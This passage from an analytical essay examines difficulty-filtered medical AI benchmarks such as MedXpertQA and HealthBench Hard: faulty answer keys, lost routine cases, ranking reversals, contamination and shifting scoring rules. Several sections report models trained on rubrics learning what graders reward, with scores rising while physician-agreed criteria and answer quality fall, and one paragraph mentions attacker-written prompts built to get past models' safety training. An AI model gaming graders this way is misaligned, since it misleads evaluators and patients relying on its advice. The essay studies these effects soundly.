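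A stronger review would have two physicians answer each question without seeing the key or any model's answer, and send disagreements to a third. At the pace of the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws*, two answers to each of MedXpertQA's 4,460 questions would take about 4,300 hours, though those clinicians also wrote critiques. A builder could save most of that time by reviewing only the questions where strong models agree on an answer other than the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal's pool has 94 such questions, which would take about 90 hours. But this would miss the 60 doubtful keys that the audit found among questions on which the leading models disagreed, about half of its total.

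Models that failed a faulty question may easily answer the corrected version, and the corrected questions in *HLE-Verified* show how much easier a question can become. A builder who corrects a question instead of deleting it therefore has to run the filter on it again, or the benchmark will contain items that nobody has shown to be hard.

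## Which clinical work drops out of the measurement

Even if every answer key is correct, a score on a filtered benchmark describes performance only on the items the filter kept. Readers usually take it to describe something larger, such as performance on licensing exams, in primary care or in medicine as a whole. Such a claim is valid only if results on the retained items carry over to its target population, the full range of tasks the claim covers.

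Ravichandran and colleagues tested their medical assistant only on HealthBench Hard, partly because they considered the subset relevant to high-stakes care. But the subset consists of 1,000 conversations on which models score low, and a low score doesn't mean that a mistake would endanger the patient. Nearly any model can tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, so filtering for difficulty would probably remove that case, even though few mistakes would do more harm than getting it wrong.

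### When the discarded items reverse a ranking

Let W be the share of the target population that the filter discarded. Li gives an identity for the difference between two models' scores:

target difference = (1 − W) × retained difference + W × discarded difference

For any score that is an average over items, such as accuracy, the difference between two models on the whole candidate pool is a weighted average of their differences on the published and discarded questions. MedXpertQA published 4,460 of 37,543 candidate questions, so the discarded share, W, is about 0.88. If model A leads model B by 5 points on the published questions and trails by 1 point on the rest, the difference over the whole pool is 0.12 × 5 − 0.88 × 1, or about −0.3 points, so B is ahead. With the same 5-point lead, any deficit above 0.67 points on the discarded questions would reverse the order.

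This value of W covers every step of the construction, including the filter on human results. If the target population is only the questions that reached the models' vote, W is 0.53, and A would have to trail by more than 4.4 points on the questions the vote removed. W can therefore be interpreted only if the target population is specified.

If a filter removes only the questions that every panel model answers correctly, those models all score the same on the removed questions, so the filter can't change their order. With a stricter rule, or when comparing a model from outside the panel, either model could have scored higher on the removed questions, and reweighting the retained questions can't reveal the difference.

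Shao and colleagues published scores on both the full and the hard versions of their datasets, and these contain a medical example of a reversal. It comes from 818 health questions in MMLU-Pro, of which 100 went into MedicalAgentsBench. The last column follows from the other two:

| Model | All 818 questions | The 100 hard ones | The other 718 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 69.7% | 15.0% | 77.3% |
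| QwQ-32B | 65.5% | 27.9% | 70.7% |

QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, scored 13 points higher than o3-mini on the hard questions but almost 7 points lower on the rest, and 4 points lower overall. Both models were on the filter panel. The prompt may also explain much of the reversal, because o3-mini scored 40.3% on the same 100 questions when prompted to reason step by step. Shao and colleagues didn't test QwQ-32B with that prompt.

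Reversals in model rankings may be uncommon. Li measured the excluded part directly for WN18RR, a test of predicting links between word meanings, whose construction leaves out 63% of the possible answers to an average query. When he restored those answers, only one of 15 pairs of models changed places, and that reversal disappeared with a different metric. But a fixed rule excluded those answers, and a filter based on model performance could affect rankings differently.

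### Routine work and unseen regressions

A difficulty filter removes cases that current models handle well, which tend to include common presentations, textbook emergencies and basic safety advice. For example, a newborn with a fever needs urgent medical assessment. If every model on the panel recommends this, the filter discards the case, and the benchmark then has no item that would reveal the mistake if a later model told the parents to wait until Monday.

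The score can even rise while the model gets worse overall. If a new model gained 10 points on the retained questions but fell from 96% to 94% on the discarded ones, its accuracy over the whole pool would drop by about half a point, given MedXpertQA's proportions.

Updating a model can make it fail questions it used to answer correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small open-weight models on general tests. The five main updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, but on one set of programming tasks, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 tasks its predecessor had solved.

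Whether a difficulty filter would hide such regressions depends on where they occur. Sheng and Lu compared pairs of questions that the old model had answered correctly, where the new model got only one right. On multiple-choice tests, the old model had been less confident about the question the new model got wrong in 65 to 84% of pairs, depending on the test and the update. Regressions on these tests are concentrated among the old model's less confident answers, and a difficulty filter might keep many of those questions. On two sets of programming tasks, the figure was between 44 and 70%, and often close to the 50% expected by chance. If free-text medical answers follow the same pattern as code, regressions could occur almost anywhere, including in advice that the old model gave with confidence. Nobody seems to have tested this on medical benchmarks, and larger models may regress less often.

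It is also unclear which medical subjects difficulty filters remove. By Flathers and colleagues' counts, mental health makes up nearly the same share of conversations in HealthBench Hard (11.9%) as in the full HealthBench (12.2%), but these shares don't show which mental health conversations were removed.

For MedicalAgentsBench, Shao and colleagues took about 100 hard questions from most datasets regardless of size, and these quotas changed the mix of subjects more than difficulty did. Questions from the Indian entrance exams fell from 28% of the total to 12%, while MedBullets practice cases rose from 3% to 10%. *ClinConsensus* lists the subjects and task themes that are over-represented at each level of difficulty, but relative to the retained set as a whole. Comparing the retained cases with the discarded ones in the same way would show what the filter removed.

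### The pool is not medicine either

Even before difficulty filtering, the pool of candidate questions may be a poor sample of clinical work. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, used a language model to sort 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks, including HealthBench, by topic and purpose. Managing a chronic disease accounted for 5.5% of the questions but 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. Prevention accounted for 2.7% of the questions and 23% of visits. Only new symptoms had about the same share in both, at 24%.

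People may well ask a chatbot different things from what they ask a doctor, and Rajkomar and colleagues call the comparison approximate. They argue that the benchmarks provide no evidence about how models perform on the missing topics, not that models do worse on them.

A difficulty filter can leave too few questions on topics that are already rare. Of the 73 questions that mentioned suicidal thoughts, 62 came from a collection of online forum posts. Only nine came from the newest benchmarks, which contain conversations and data from wearable devices. A filter that keeps one item in five, as HealthBench Hard does, would leave about two of those nine if it kept them at the same rate as the rest, which is too few to show how a chatbot responds to someone in a crisis.

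A benchmark builder can instead start from the target population. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a Polish study of primary care, used 150 synthetic cases, distributed according to how often selected diagnosis codes appeared in national health-service data for 2024. An average score over those cases should reflect everyday practice better than an average over hard ones. But a disease that accounts for one visit in a thousand probably won't appear among 150 cases, so a proportional sample of this size is likely to miss the rare diseases that hard benchmarks cover.

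### Why a low score is not a failure rate

GPT-4o's 32.2% on the hard part of MedQA measures its accuracy on difficult questions, not on the licensing exam as a whole. Similarly, a model's failure rate on difficult cases can be far higher than its failure rate across all patients. Suppose difficult cases make up 2% of a clinic's work, and a model handles 20% of those and 97% of the rest correctly. It fails 80% of the difficult cases but only 4.5% of all cases. Calculating the overall rate requires knowing how common difficult cases are and how the model does on ordinary ones, and a hard benchmark provides neither.

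Failure rates can also be much higher in practice than on an unfiltered benchmark. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial in which members of the public consulted language models about medical scenarios written by doctors. The models identified the right condition 95% of the time when given a complete description written by a doctor. Accuracy fell to 83% with descriptions written by users, to 64% when the information came out over several turns, and to 34% in the trial itself, where people made the final decision. People without access to a model did just as well as those who had one.

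Raman and colleagues attribute 31 points of the drop to how information reached the model and the remaining 30 to what people did with its answers. They warn that the breakdown within the 31 points depends on the order in which they relaxed the assumptions. None of the drop comes from harder medical problems. A filter applied to the doctor-written descriptions would have discarded nearly all of these cases as too easy, yet most people who consulted a model about them didn't identify the right condition.

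### What a hard set can measure

Some abilities are visible only on difficult cases. If hard questions require kinds of reasoning that easy ones don't, removing the easy questions can show where that reasoning fails. In a representative sample, a high average score would hide those failures.

Shao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that filtered questions differ in this way. Four medical students in their clinical years rated 180 questions, ten from the full version and ten from the hard part of each of nine sets. They rated each question by the smallest number of separate inferences needed to reach the answer, from one for direct recall to five or more for cases with conflicting evidence. Most questions in the full versions of MMLU and MMLU-Pro needed one or two steps, whereas ratings for the hard questions shifted strongly towards four and five.

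The students agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Kappa ranged from 0.73 on MedQA to 0.11 on MedBullets, so the MedBullets ratings are close to useless. Kappa tends to be low when the items hardly differ, and even the full version of MedBullets consists of demanding cases.

Filtering by model performance may not explain the whole shift, because Shao and colleagues also favored questions with several reasoning steps when choosing the hard set. The number of steps doesn't show which skill a question tests. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes both MedXpertQA and MedicalAgentsBench for not linking their hard questions to specific reasoning abilities. A model could score 30% because it can't weigh conflicting findings, miscalculates doses, or hasn't learned about rare diseases,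 and these problems need different remedies.

A test of the most difficult cases is valid if its builders present it as one. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), which contains 50 radiology cases chosen to probe the limits of models, acknowledges spectrum bias. In research on diagnostic tests, this term means the distortion that occurs when the cases in a study differ from those in ordinary practice. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests simulated panels of specialists on published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, likewise warns that such records contain too many unusual and difficult cases. Scores on hard cases alone can support a claim that models miss many findings in cases experts consider hard, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know how often a model misreads a routine chest X-ray.

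### ClinEdge

*ClinEdge* also aims to test difficult cases, but it selects them by doctors' judgment rather than by model scores. Each of its 32 cases comes from a real patient and had to contain at least one feature that experienced clinicians expected to mislead a model relying on familiar patterns. Examples include a second fracture that is easy to miss, an implant whose type determines the operation, a history that contradicts the X-ray, and a condition that is best left alone. The correct answers come from the patients' records, including the findings at surgery.

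Seven systems answered every case through their public interfaces, and 47 of the 224 answers passed (21.0%). Pass rates for individual systems ranged from 15.6% to 25.0%. There were eleven cases that no system passed, often because the systems missed the same finding, and only one that every system passed. On nine of the eleven multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. The design may partly explain this, since several of the wrong options were answers AI systems had given to open-ended versions of the questions.

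Selecting cases by doctors' expectations avoids the own-vote penalty for choosing them and doesn't depend on which models existed at the time. But it still picks cases for expected failure, and W is unknown because there is no count of the patients the doctors passed over. The benchmark also has no ordinary cases or physicians' answers for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the low pass rate comes from the chosen traps and how much from a general weakness in reading X-rays, which 27 of the cases include. The builders warn against treating the failure rates as everyday error rates. Coverage is also narrow, since nearly every case involves orthopaedics or radiology, and six of the patients appear twice, once in each question format.

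The ranking is even less informative than the pass rates. Microsoft Copilot and Sarvam 105B, an open-weight model, passed eight cases each, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and DeepSeek Vision passed five. The best and worst systems got different verdicts on eleven cases, so the better one must have passed seven of these and the worse one four (exact test, p = 0.55). A split of eleven cases would have to be at least 10 to 1 to be significant at the 5% level. Changing the question format mattered more than changing the system. In the six scenarios that appear in both formats, the same system passed one version and failed the other in 16 of 42 comparisons.

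*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a scoring scheme for medical benchmarks, gives a benchmark full marks for distinguishing models only if it has shown statistically significant differences between them. *ClinEdge* would not get full marks on this criterion, although its builders ran significance tests and drew no conclusions from the models' ranking.

### Crowding near the bottom

The systems are hard to separate partly because there are few cases and partly because scores are low. Only 20 of the 32 cases distinguish between any of the seven systems. On nine of those 20, only one system passed, so those nine don't help rank the other six.

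The effect isn't limited to *ClinEdge*. Suppose model B is always better than model A in the sense that its odds of a correct answer are twice as high. The gap between their scores still depends on how hard the questions are:

| Model A | Model B | Gap in points | Questions needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 17 | about 65 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 | about 140 |
| 2% | 4% | 2 | about 600 |

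The last column gives the number of questions at which the gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, assuming the two models' answers are independent. The numbers would be the same for scores equally close to 100%. Filtering too severely therefore replaces a benchmark where models' scores cluster near the top with one where they cluster near the bottom, usually with fewer questions left to tell the models apart.

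With multiple-choice questions, scores start to bunch together at a higher level, near the score expected from guessing. On the full MedMCQA set, Shao and colleagues measured 68.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 63.0% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the 100 hard questions, Haiku scored 22.7% and Sonnet 9.8%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so Haiku's lead is poor evidence that it knows more medicine.

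## How filtering interacts with contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark question and its answer, so the model may answer correctly from memory. A difficulty filter can't distinguish a memorised answer from one the model worked out, so it tends to discard memorised questions along with easy ones. Suppose a model has memorised 10% of a pool, and answers 95% of those questions and 70% of the others correctly. Memorised questions then make up only about 2% of the questions it misses. A filtered benchmark should therefore contain a smaller share of questions memorised by the models used to filter it, but not of questions memorised only by other models.

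### The half-question test

Shao and colleagues tested for memorisation in MedicalAgentsBench by giving models the first half of each question, without the answer options, and asking them to write the second half. They scored each continuation's similarity to the real text from 0 to 100%, based on how many single-character edits it would take to make them match. OpenAI's models had median scores of 20 to 25%. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.3 70B had far higher similarity scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and some models reproduced questions almost word for word.

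Every model scored lower on the memorisation test for the hard part of the benchmark than for the full datasets. The difficulty filter may have caused this by removing memorised questions. The test itself may also have helped select the hard part, since Shao and colleagues describe it as a step for filtering out potentially memorised questions. Or hard questions may have been rarer online to begin with. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, whereas specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate.

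The test can also miss exposure. A close match is strong evidence of memorisation, but nobody knows how many memorised questions the test misses. A model may have learned a case from a translation or reworded study guide, and pick the right option without being able to reproduce the question. Developers may also train models not to repeat source text, which would lower the similarity score without removing the knowledge. This matters because Shao and colleagues used only OpenAI models in their main comparison of methods, on the grounds that those had the lowest similarity scores.

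Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a similar test on twelve newer models with 180 questions, with and without naming the dataset. Naming it made no difference on average, and only 14 of the 4,320 continuations matched the original text nearly word for word.

### Questions that only outside models have memorised

Filtering against a panel model can remove the questions that model has memorised, but not those that only other models have memorised. Suppose models P, U and V can all work out the same 60 of 100 questions. P has memorised ten questions and U has memorised ten others, and six of each ten are among the 60. The builder discards every question that P answers correctly.

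| Model | Questions memorised | Score on all 100 | Score on the 36 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (used for filtering) | 10 | 64% | 0% |
| U (outside the panel) | 10 others | 64% | 11% |
| V (outside the panel) | none | 60% | 0% |

The filter removes all ten questions that P memorised but keeps the four that U can answer only from memory, because P misses them. U's lead over V, which comes entirely from memory, grows from 4 points to 11. U also leads P, although the two are equally able and equally contaminated. P's score of zero is an extreme case of the own-vote penalty that Li measured.

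The effect disappears if all the models have memorised the same questions, which may have been roughly the case on older general tests. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared 47 public models, mostly from the period of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on the original and paraphrased questions of four benchmarks. The rankings on the two versions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. Two separate checks agreed that a model had gained more from contamination than the others in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. A newly published hard set is different because models trained after its release may have seen it, while the panel used to filter it was tested before the set existed.

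Wrong answer keys add to the advantage of memorisation, because a model that has memorised the keys gets full marks even on the faulty questions, while a physician who answers them correctly loses the points.

### Rebuilding questions from their answer options

Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested familiarity in the opposite direction by showing each of the twelve models only the answer options and asking it to write the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the result matched the original. They used 2,576 questions, leaving out PubMedQA because its options never vary. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a matching question in 9% of cases and Qwen 3.7 Plus did so in 27%.

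On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% of those they couldn't, a gap of 7.4 points. The gap grew to 14.5 points when they had to answer without seeing the options. But most correct answers were to questions the models couldn't rebuild. Depending on the model, it answered 56 to 71% of all questions correctly without being able to rebuild them, and both rebuilt and correctly answered 7 to 25%.

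A model can rebuild a question without remembering it, since the four answer options often reveal what the question must be about. Two AI raters examined 120 successful reconstructions and judged that a model could have inferred 107 of them from the options and textbook knowledge. They found no distinctive detail that only memory could supply, although the prompt had discouraged models from adding patient details. Much of the 7.4-point gap may therefore be due to difficulty, because an easy question is easier both to answer and to rebuild.

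Even if rebuilding did indicate memorisation, a difficulty filter would be a crude way to remove memorised questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus could rebuild 690 of the 2,576 questions. A filter that discarded everything Qwen answered correctly would remove about 650 of those, but also about 1,660 that Qwen couldn't rebuild. Qwen could rebuild 15% of the roughly 270 questions left. So a question's removal is weak evidence that a model had memorised it, and a question that remains may still be familiar, even to the model used for filtering.

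### Training on the discarded cases

Once a hard set is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain it. Zuo and colleagues ask people not to train on MedXpertQA, even on reworded versions, and not to post examples online, but the request works only if everyone cooperates.

On rubric benchmarks, training on the cases outside the hard set can also raise a model's score on the hard set. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model answers a case several times, a grader scores each answer against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B this way on the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside HealthBench Hard. The model's score on Hard rose from 0.147 to 0.500, above GPT-5's 0.462.

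None of the Hard conversations were in the training data, so the gain can't come from memorising them. The model may have become better at medicine, or it may have learned what HealthBench's rubrics reward. During training its answers grew to the length limit, becoming more complete and more responsive to context but less concise and readable. When Ye and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate the benchmark's ideal answers, its score on Hard fell almost to zero, so the gain seems to have come from the rubrics.

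*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggests that such gains can be misleading. In its experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics from a separate collection, RubricHub. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in verbose text. Two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons, but no clinicians graded the answers.

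In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained a model on HealthBench and found that its training reward rose while three stronger graders gave its answers lower scores. The two training graders were too generous. When the researchers deleted the content a criterion required, one grader still gave credit in 82% of cases and the other in 70%. In a separate experiment, they trained three small models on conversations outside HealthBench Hard. Standard rubric training raised their scores on Hard's accuracy criteria by only 1.7 to 2.9 points. Ye and colleagues had found a 35-point gain across all criteria. Much of that gain may have come from criteria other than accuracy, although the models and training methods also differed.

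Other researchers divide HealthBench differently, which makes later scores hard to compare. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on a random 4,000 of the 5,000 conversations, which would include about 800 of the 1,000 Hard conversations. *RubricsTree* (2026) takes both its training and test conversations from the subset with physician-agreed criteria.

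*Health-SCORE* (2026) counts HealthBench Hard as a test of how well training carries over to unfamiliar data. That label seems too strong, because the test conversations come from the same benchmark as the training data. Its other test, CSEDB, is more convincing because the data source, task format and type of rubric all differ. A HealthBench Hard score is therefore difficult to interpret unless the developer says which HealthBench conversations and rubrics, if any, the model was trained on.

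### Sending candidate questions to commercial models

Filtering can itself expose a benchmark, because the panel models receive every candidate question, including any the builder plans to keep secret. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, received MedXpertQA's original questions because their models voted on them and reworded them. A company's terms of service determine whether it may train on such material, and builders could report which terms applied. If filtering uses rubric scores and a commercial model does the grading, the company that runs the model also receives the grading criteria.

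Builders can avoid this by running open-weight models on their own computers, and some of these models are now strong. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored within 1.5 points of the best model across the four exams that Nananukul and Kejriwal used, though a model of that size needs expensive hardware.

### Rewritten, new and held-out questions

MedXpertQA relies mainly on rewording questions to limit contamination. Zuo and colleagues checked the effect by comparing GPT-4o's reasoning with the explanations published alongside the original questions. After the rewording, one measure of text overlap fell from 0.189 to 0.166 and another from 0.269 to 0.242. Both drops are small, the overlap was already low, and GPT-4o had helped with the rewording. A third measure, perplexity, normally shows how predictable a text is to a model, but here it averaged more than 10²⁰⁰, which is too extreme to interpret.

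Xiao and Cheng provide better evidence on rewording, from models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After correction for differences in difficulty, models trained on the original questions scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, so rewording removes at least part of the advantage of that training. But models trained on the paraphrases scored 33.4 points higher on them than on newly written questions of the same kind, so a reworded question can also become contaminated once it is public.

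New cases protect better against contamination. *LiveMedBench* (2026) collects cases every week from online medical communities, and 84% of the models it tested did significantly worse on cases from after their training cutoff. In *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 points lower on those published after its cutoff. Contamination could explain these drops, but so could harder recent cases or changes in medical practice. A difficulty filter is also harder to justify for new cases, because a model can't have memorised a case that didn't exist when it was trained. Discarding the new cases it answers correctly therefore removes good evidence of its ability.

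Builders can also keep cases private, as *ClinEdge* does with 28 of its 32. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend a private set, new questions on a dated schedule, and separate scores for questions released after a model's training cutoff. But outsiders can't check the answer keys of private questions, which is a serious drawback when filtering has concentrated errors in those keys. Testing a commercial model also means sending the private cases to the company, so they stay secret only if the company doesn't keep or reuse them.

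The HealthBench results also show that keeping the hard cases private does not stop developers from training on similar public cases whose rubrics reward the same habits. A held-out set protects better if different clinicians write its cases and criteria, because learning only the style of the public rubrics would then help a model less.

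## Comparing scores across model generations

The builder of a filtered benchmark can keep the same questions as new models are released, or filter the question pool again once the benchmark becomes too easy. Keeping the questions fixed means every model takes the same test, but those questions were selected because older models got them wrong, so newer models can gain more on them than on other medical tasks. If the pool is refiltered, each version is harder than the last, and an unchanged model scores lower. Scoring rules also tend to change between generations. On HealthBench Hard, rule changes have shifted a single model's score by more than scores have shifted over a year of new models.

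### HealthBench Hard from GPT-4o to GPT-5

HealthBench Hard, the 1,000 HealthBench conversations with low average model scores, is the best-documented frozen set in medicine. OpenAI charted the scores of its earlier models in August 2025, and OpenAI added GPT-5's later that month. Hard makes up a fifth of the full set, so the average on the other 4,000 conversations follows by subtraction:

| Model | Full set | Hard | Other 4,000 (calculated) |
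|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | at least 40.0 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 50.3 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.2 | 46.2 | 72.5 |

GPT-4o's 0.0 means only that its average was zero or below, because penalties can make the average negative but the published score stops at zero. The actual average could have been −1 or −15. Between o3-mini (37.8 on the full set, 4.0 on Hard) and o1, the Hard score rises by about one point for each point on the full set. If that rate also held for weaker models, GPT-4o's average would be roughly −2. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 is therefore at least 7.9 points and probably closer to ten. The floor can also hide progress completely, since a model that improves from −10 to −1 scores 0.0 both times.

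From o3 to GPT-5, the score rose by 14.6 points on Hard but only 5.6 on the other conversations. Much of the difference arises because scores on Hard had more room to rise. The gain closed 21% of the distance to full marks on Hard and 17% on the rest. From o1 to o3, the gain was again larger on Hard in points (23.7 against 16.6), but smaller as a share of that distance (26% against 33%). So these scores give little sign that the newer models improved only on the weaknesses concentrated in Hard. Still, the 14.6-point gain overstates GPT-5's progress on health questions in general, because it is about twice the 7.4-point gain on the full set.

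Ratios between scores on a difficulty-filtered set need the same caution. OpenAI reports that hallucinations in challenging health conversations fell eightfold from o3 to GPT-5. It tested the models on HealthBench Hard conversations with criteria that at least two physicians had validated. Those conversations were selected because models did badly on them, so the hallucination rate in everyday conversations may have fallen by much more or much less.

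### The scoring change of 2026

OpenAI publishes HealthBench results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched to "an updated implementation of HealthBench", without saying there what the update changed, and began adjusting scores for answer length.

The adjustment addresses a known weakness of rubrics, which is that a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much the score rises with length. An answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. On Hard, each additional 500 characters costs 3.92 points, compared with 2.99 on the full set and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, and shorter answers earn a bonus at the same rate:

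adjusted score = unadjusted score − 3.92 × (length − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5's published score on Hard has fallen from 46.2 to 34.7. With the new implementation it scored 41.6, which is 4.6 points lower. Part of that drop could also reflect a different version of the model, since OpenAI warns in its later cards that comparison figures may come from updated versions. GPT-5's answers averaged 2,880 characters, so the length adjustment takes off another 3.92 × 1.76 = 6.9 points.

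The scores below all use the new rules. Those for the two newest models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). It applies the same penalties as the April card and repeats that card's figures for GPT-5.5, so results from the two cards can be compared.

| Model | Hard, unadjusted | Answer length on Hard | Hard, adjusted | Full set, adjusted | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
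| GPT-5 | 41.6 | 2,880 | 34.7 | 57.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.4 | 4,049 | 25.4 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.9 | 2,585 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.3 | 2,161 | 29.1 | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.8 | 2,289 | 31.5 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1 | 1,751 | 33.1 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2 | 1,697 | 36.6 | 58.3 | 64.7 |

Whether OpenAI's models improved on Hard in the year after GPT-5 depends on the length adjustment. GPT-5 has the highest unadjusted score of the seven models, 7.4 points above GPT-6 Astra, but Astra leads GPT-5 by 1.9 points after the adjustment. The adjustment also moves GPT-5.1 from second place to last. Flathers and colleagues found a margin of error of about four points on 119 of the 1,000 Hard conversations, which implies about 1.4 points on the full set, so Astra's adjusted lead is small.

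Some adjustment for length is reasonable, because a patient gains little from an answer padded to 4,000 characters. But a straight line is reliable only near the lengths OpenAI tested. Without a limit, it would give an empty answer a bonus of 15.7 points on Hard, about twice o1's original score. OpenAI also estimated the line from its own models, and other developers' models may gain more or less from extra length.

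### What a gain on Hard says about other tasks

In a newer pair of models, scores rose much more on the frozen subset than elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday chats, with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol made for ChatGPT. Without length adjustment, the score rose by 5.8 points on Hard and by 1.2 on the full set. Hard makes up a fifth of the full set, so its gain contributes about 1.2 points, which is the entire rise, and the average on the other 4,000 conversations did not change. The newer model's answers were shorter, which lowered its unadjusted score. After adjustment, the gain was 8.5 points on Hard and about 2.4 on the other conversations.

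The mismatch is reversed over the longer period from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Adjusted scores rose by 1.9 points on Hard and 0.6 on the full set, but by 18.5 on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models", meaning that measurement errors now hide real differences. It recommends Professional for tracking further progress and says that gains there have been much better at predicting gains on its internal evaluations, but it doesn't give those results in the card. OpenAI's October addendum to the card, for GPT-6.1 Terra, still has a HealthBench section.

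Noise from physician disagreement probably can't explain why scores on Hard stop below 40. If physicians disputed criteria worth half of the points, a perfect answer that earned half of the disputed points would still score 75. The model that Ye and colleagues trained on HealthBench rubrics also reached 50.0 on Hard, though with very long answers and no length adjustment. The models' answers may lack content that physicians want, or the rubrics may reward more content than fits in 2,000 characters, but total scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

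One of OpenAI's tests outside medicine shows more clearly the effect of building a test around older models' failures. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to get past the safety training of earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse fewer of these requests than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra's resistance wasn't limited to familiar attacks, OpenAI had an attacker that played no part in Astra's training write half of the prompts.

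### Graders and settings

The grader can also change a frozen set's scores, and it doesn't move every model by the same amount. Inspect Evals reran three models on 250 conversations from each set, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader:

| Model | Full set, published | Full set, rerun | Hard, published | Hard, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.398 | 0.08 | 0.180 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.387 | 0.02 | 0.205 |
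| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.466 | 0.19 | 0.243 |

On the full set, the reruns are within about five points of the published scores. On Hard, Claude gains more than 18 points, and the spread between the three models shrinks from 17 points to about six. The standard errors on Hard are about two points, so the small sample can't explain Claude's gain. Only Gemini was rerun with a later version than the published one.

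These results make it risky to compare the old and new OpenAI scores directly. GPT-5's score on Hard fell by 4.6 points with the new implementation. If o3 lost the same amount, its score would fall from 31.6 to 27.0, and GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted lead over it would be about seven points instead of 2.6. But GPT-5's drop may be a poor guide to o3's, because Claude's score on Hard changed nearly twice as much as o1's in the reruns. Rescoring o3 and GPT-4o with the new implementation would make the scores comparable, as long as OpenAI can still run the same versions.

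Reasoning effort can also differ between cards. In the August card, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings in use and capability evaluations at the highest, but it doesn't say which applies to HealthBench. The ChatGPT version of GPT-5.6 Sol in that card scored 54.0 on Professional, while the GPT-5.6 Sol in the September card scored 60.5, so a chart labelled only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could show either score. Even under fixed rules, a score can change after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results because of a misconfiguration.

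### MedXpertQA's starting scores

The o1 score of 44.67% on MedXpertQA's text questions, a common starting point for comparisons, is also imprecise. Zuo and colleagues tested o1 on a random 10% of the benchmark because running all of it was too expensive. The published percentages match 109 correct answers out of 244. With so few questions, o1's accuracy on the full text set could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 51%, so a later model that scored 50% on the full set might be no better than o1.

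A fair comparison would use the same 244 questions. Zuo and colleagues published the random seed, so another team should be able to reconstruct the sample. Such a paired comparison is also usually more precise.

MedXpertQA also reports scores for a newer generation of models on the same fixed questions. None of the eight models used to filter the questions was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, scored 37.8% on the text questions, while V3 scored 24.2%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model related to Qwen2.5-32B, scored only three points higher than that model (18.0% against 15.1%). Being a different kind of model from those used for filtering may help, but the quality of the reasoning training seems to matter at least as much.

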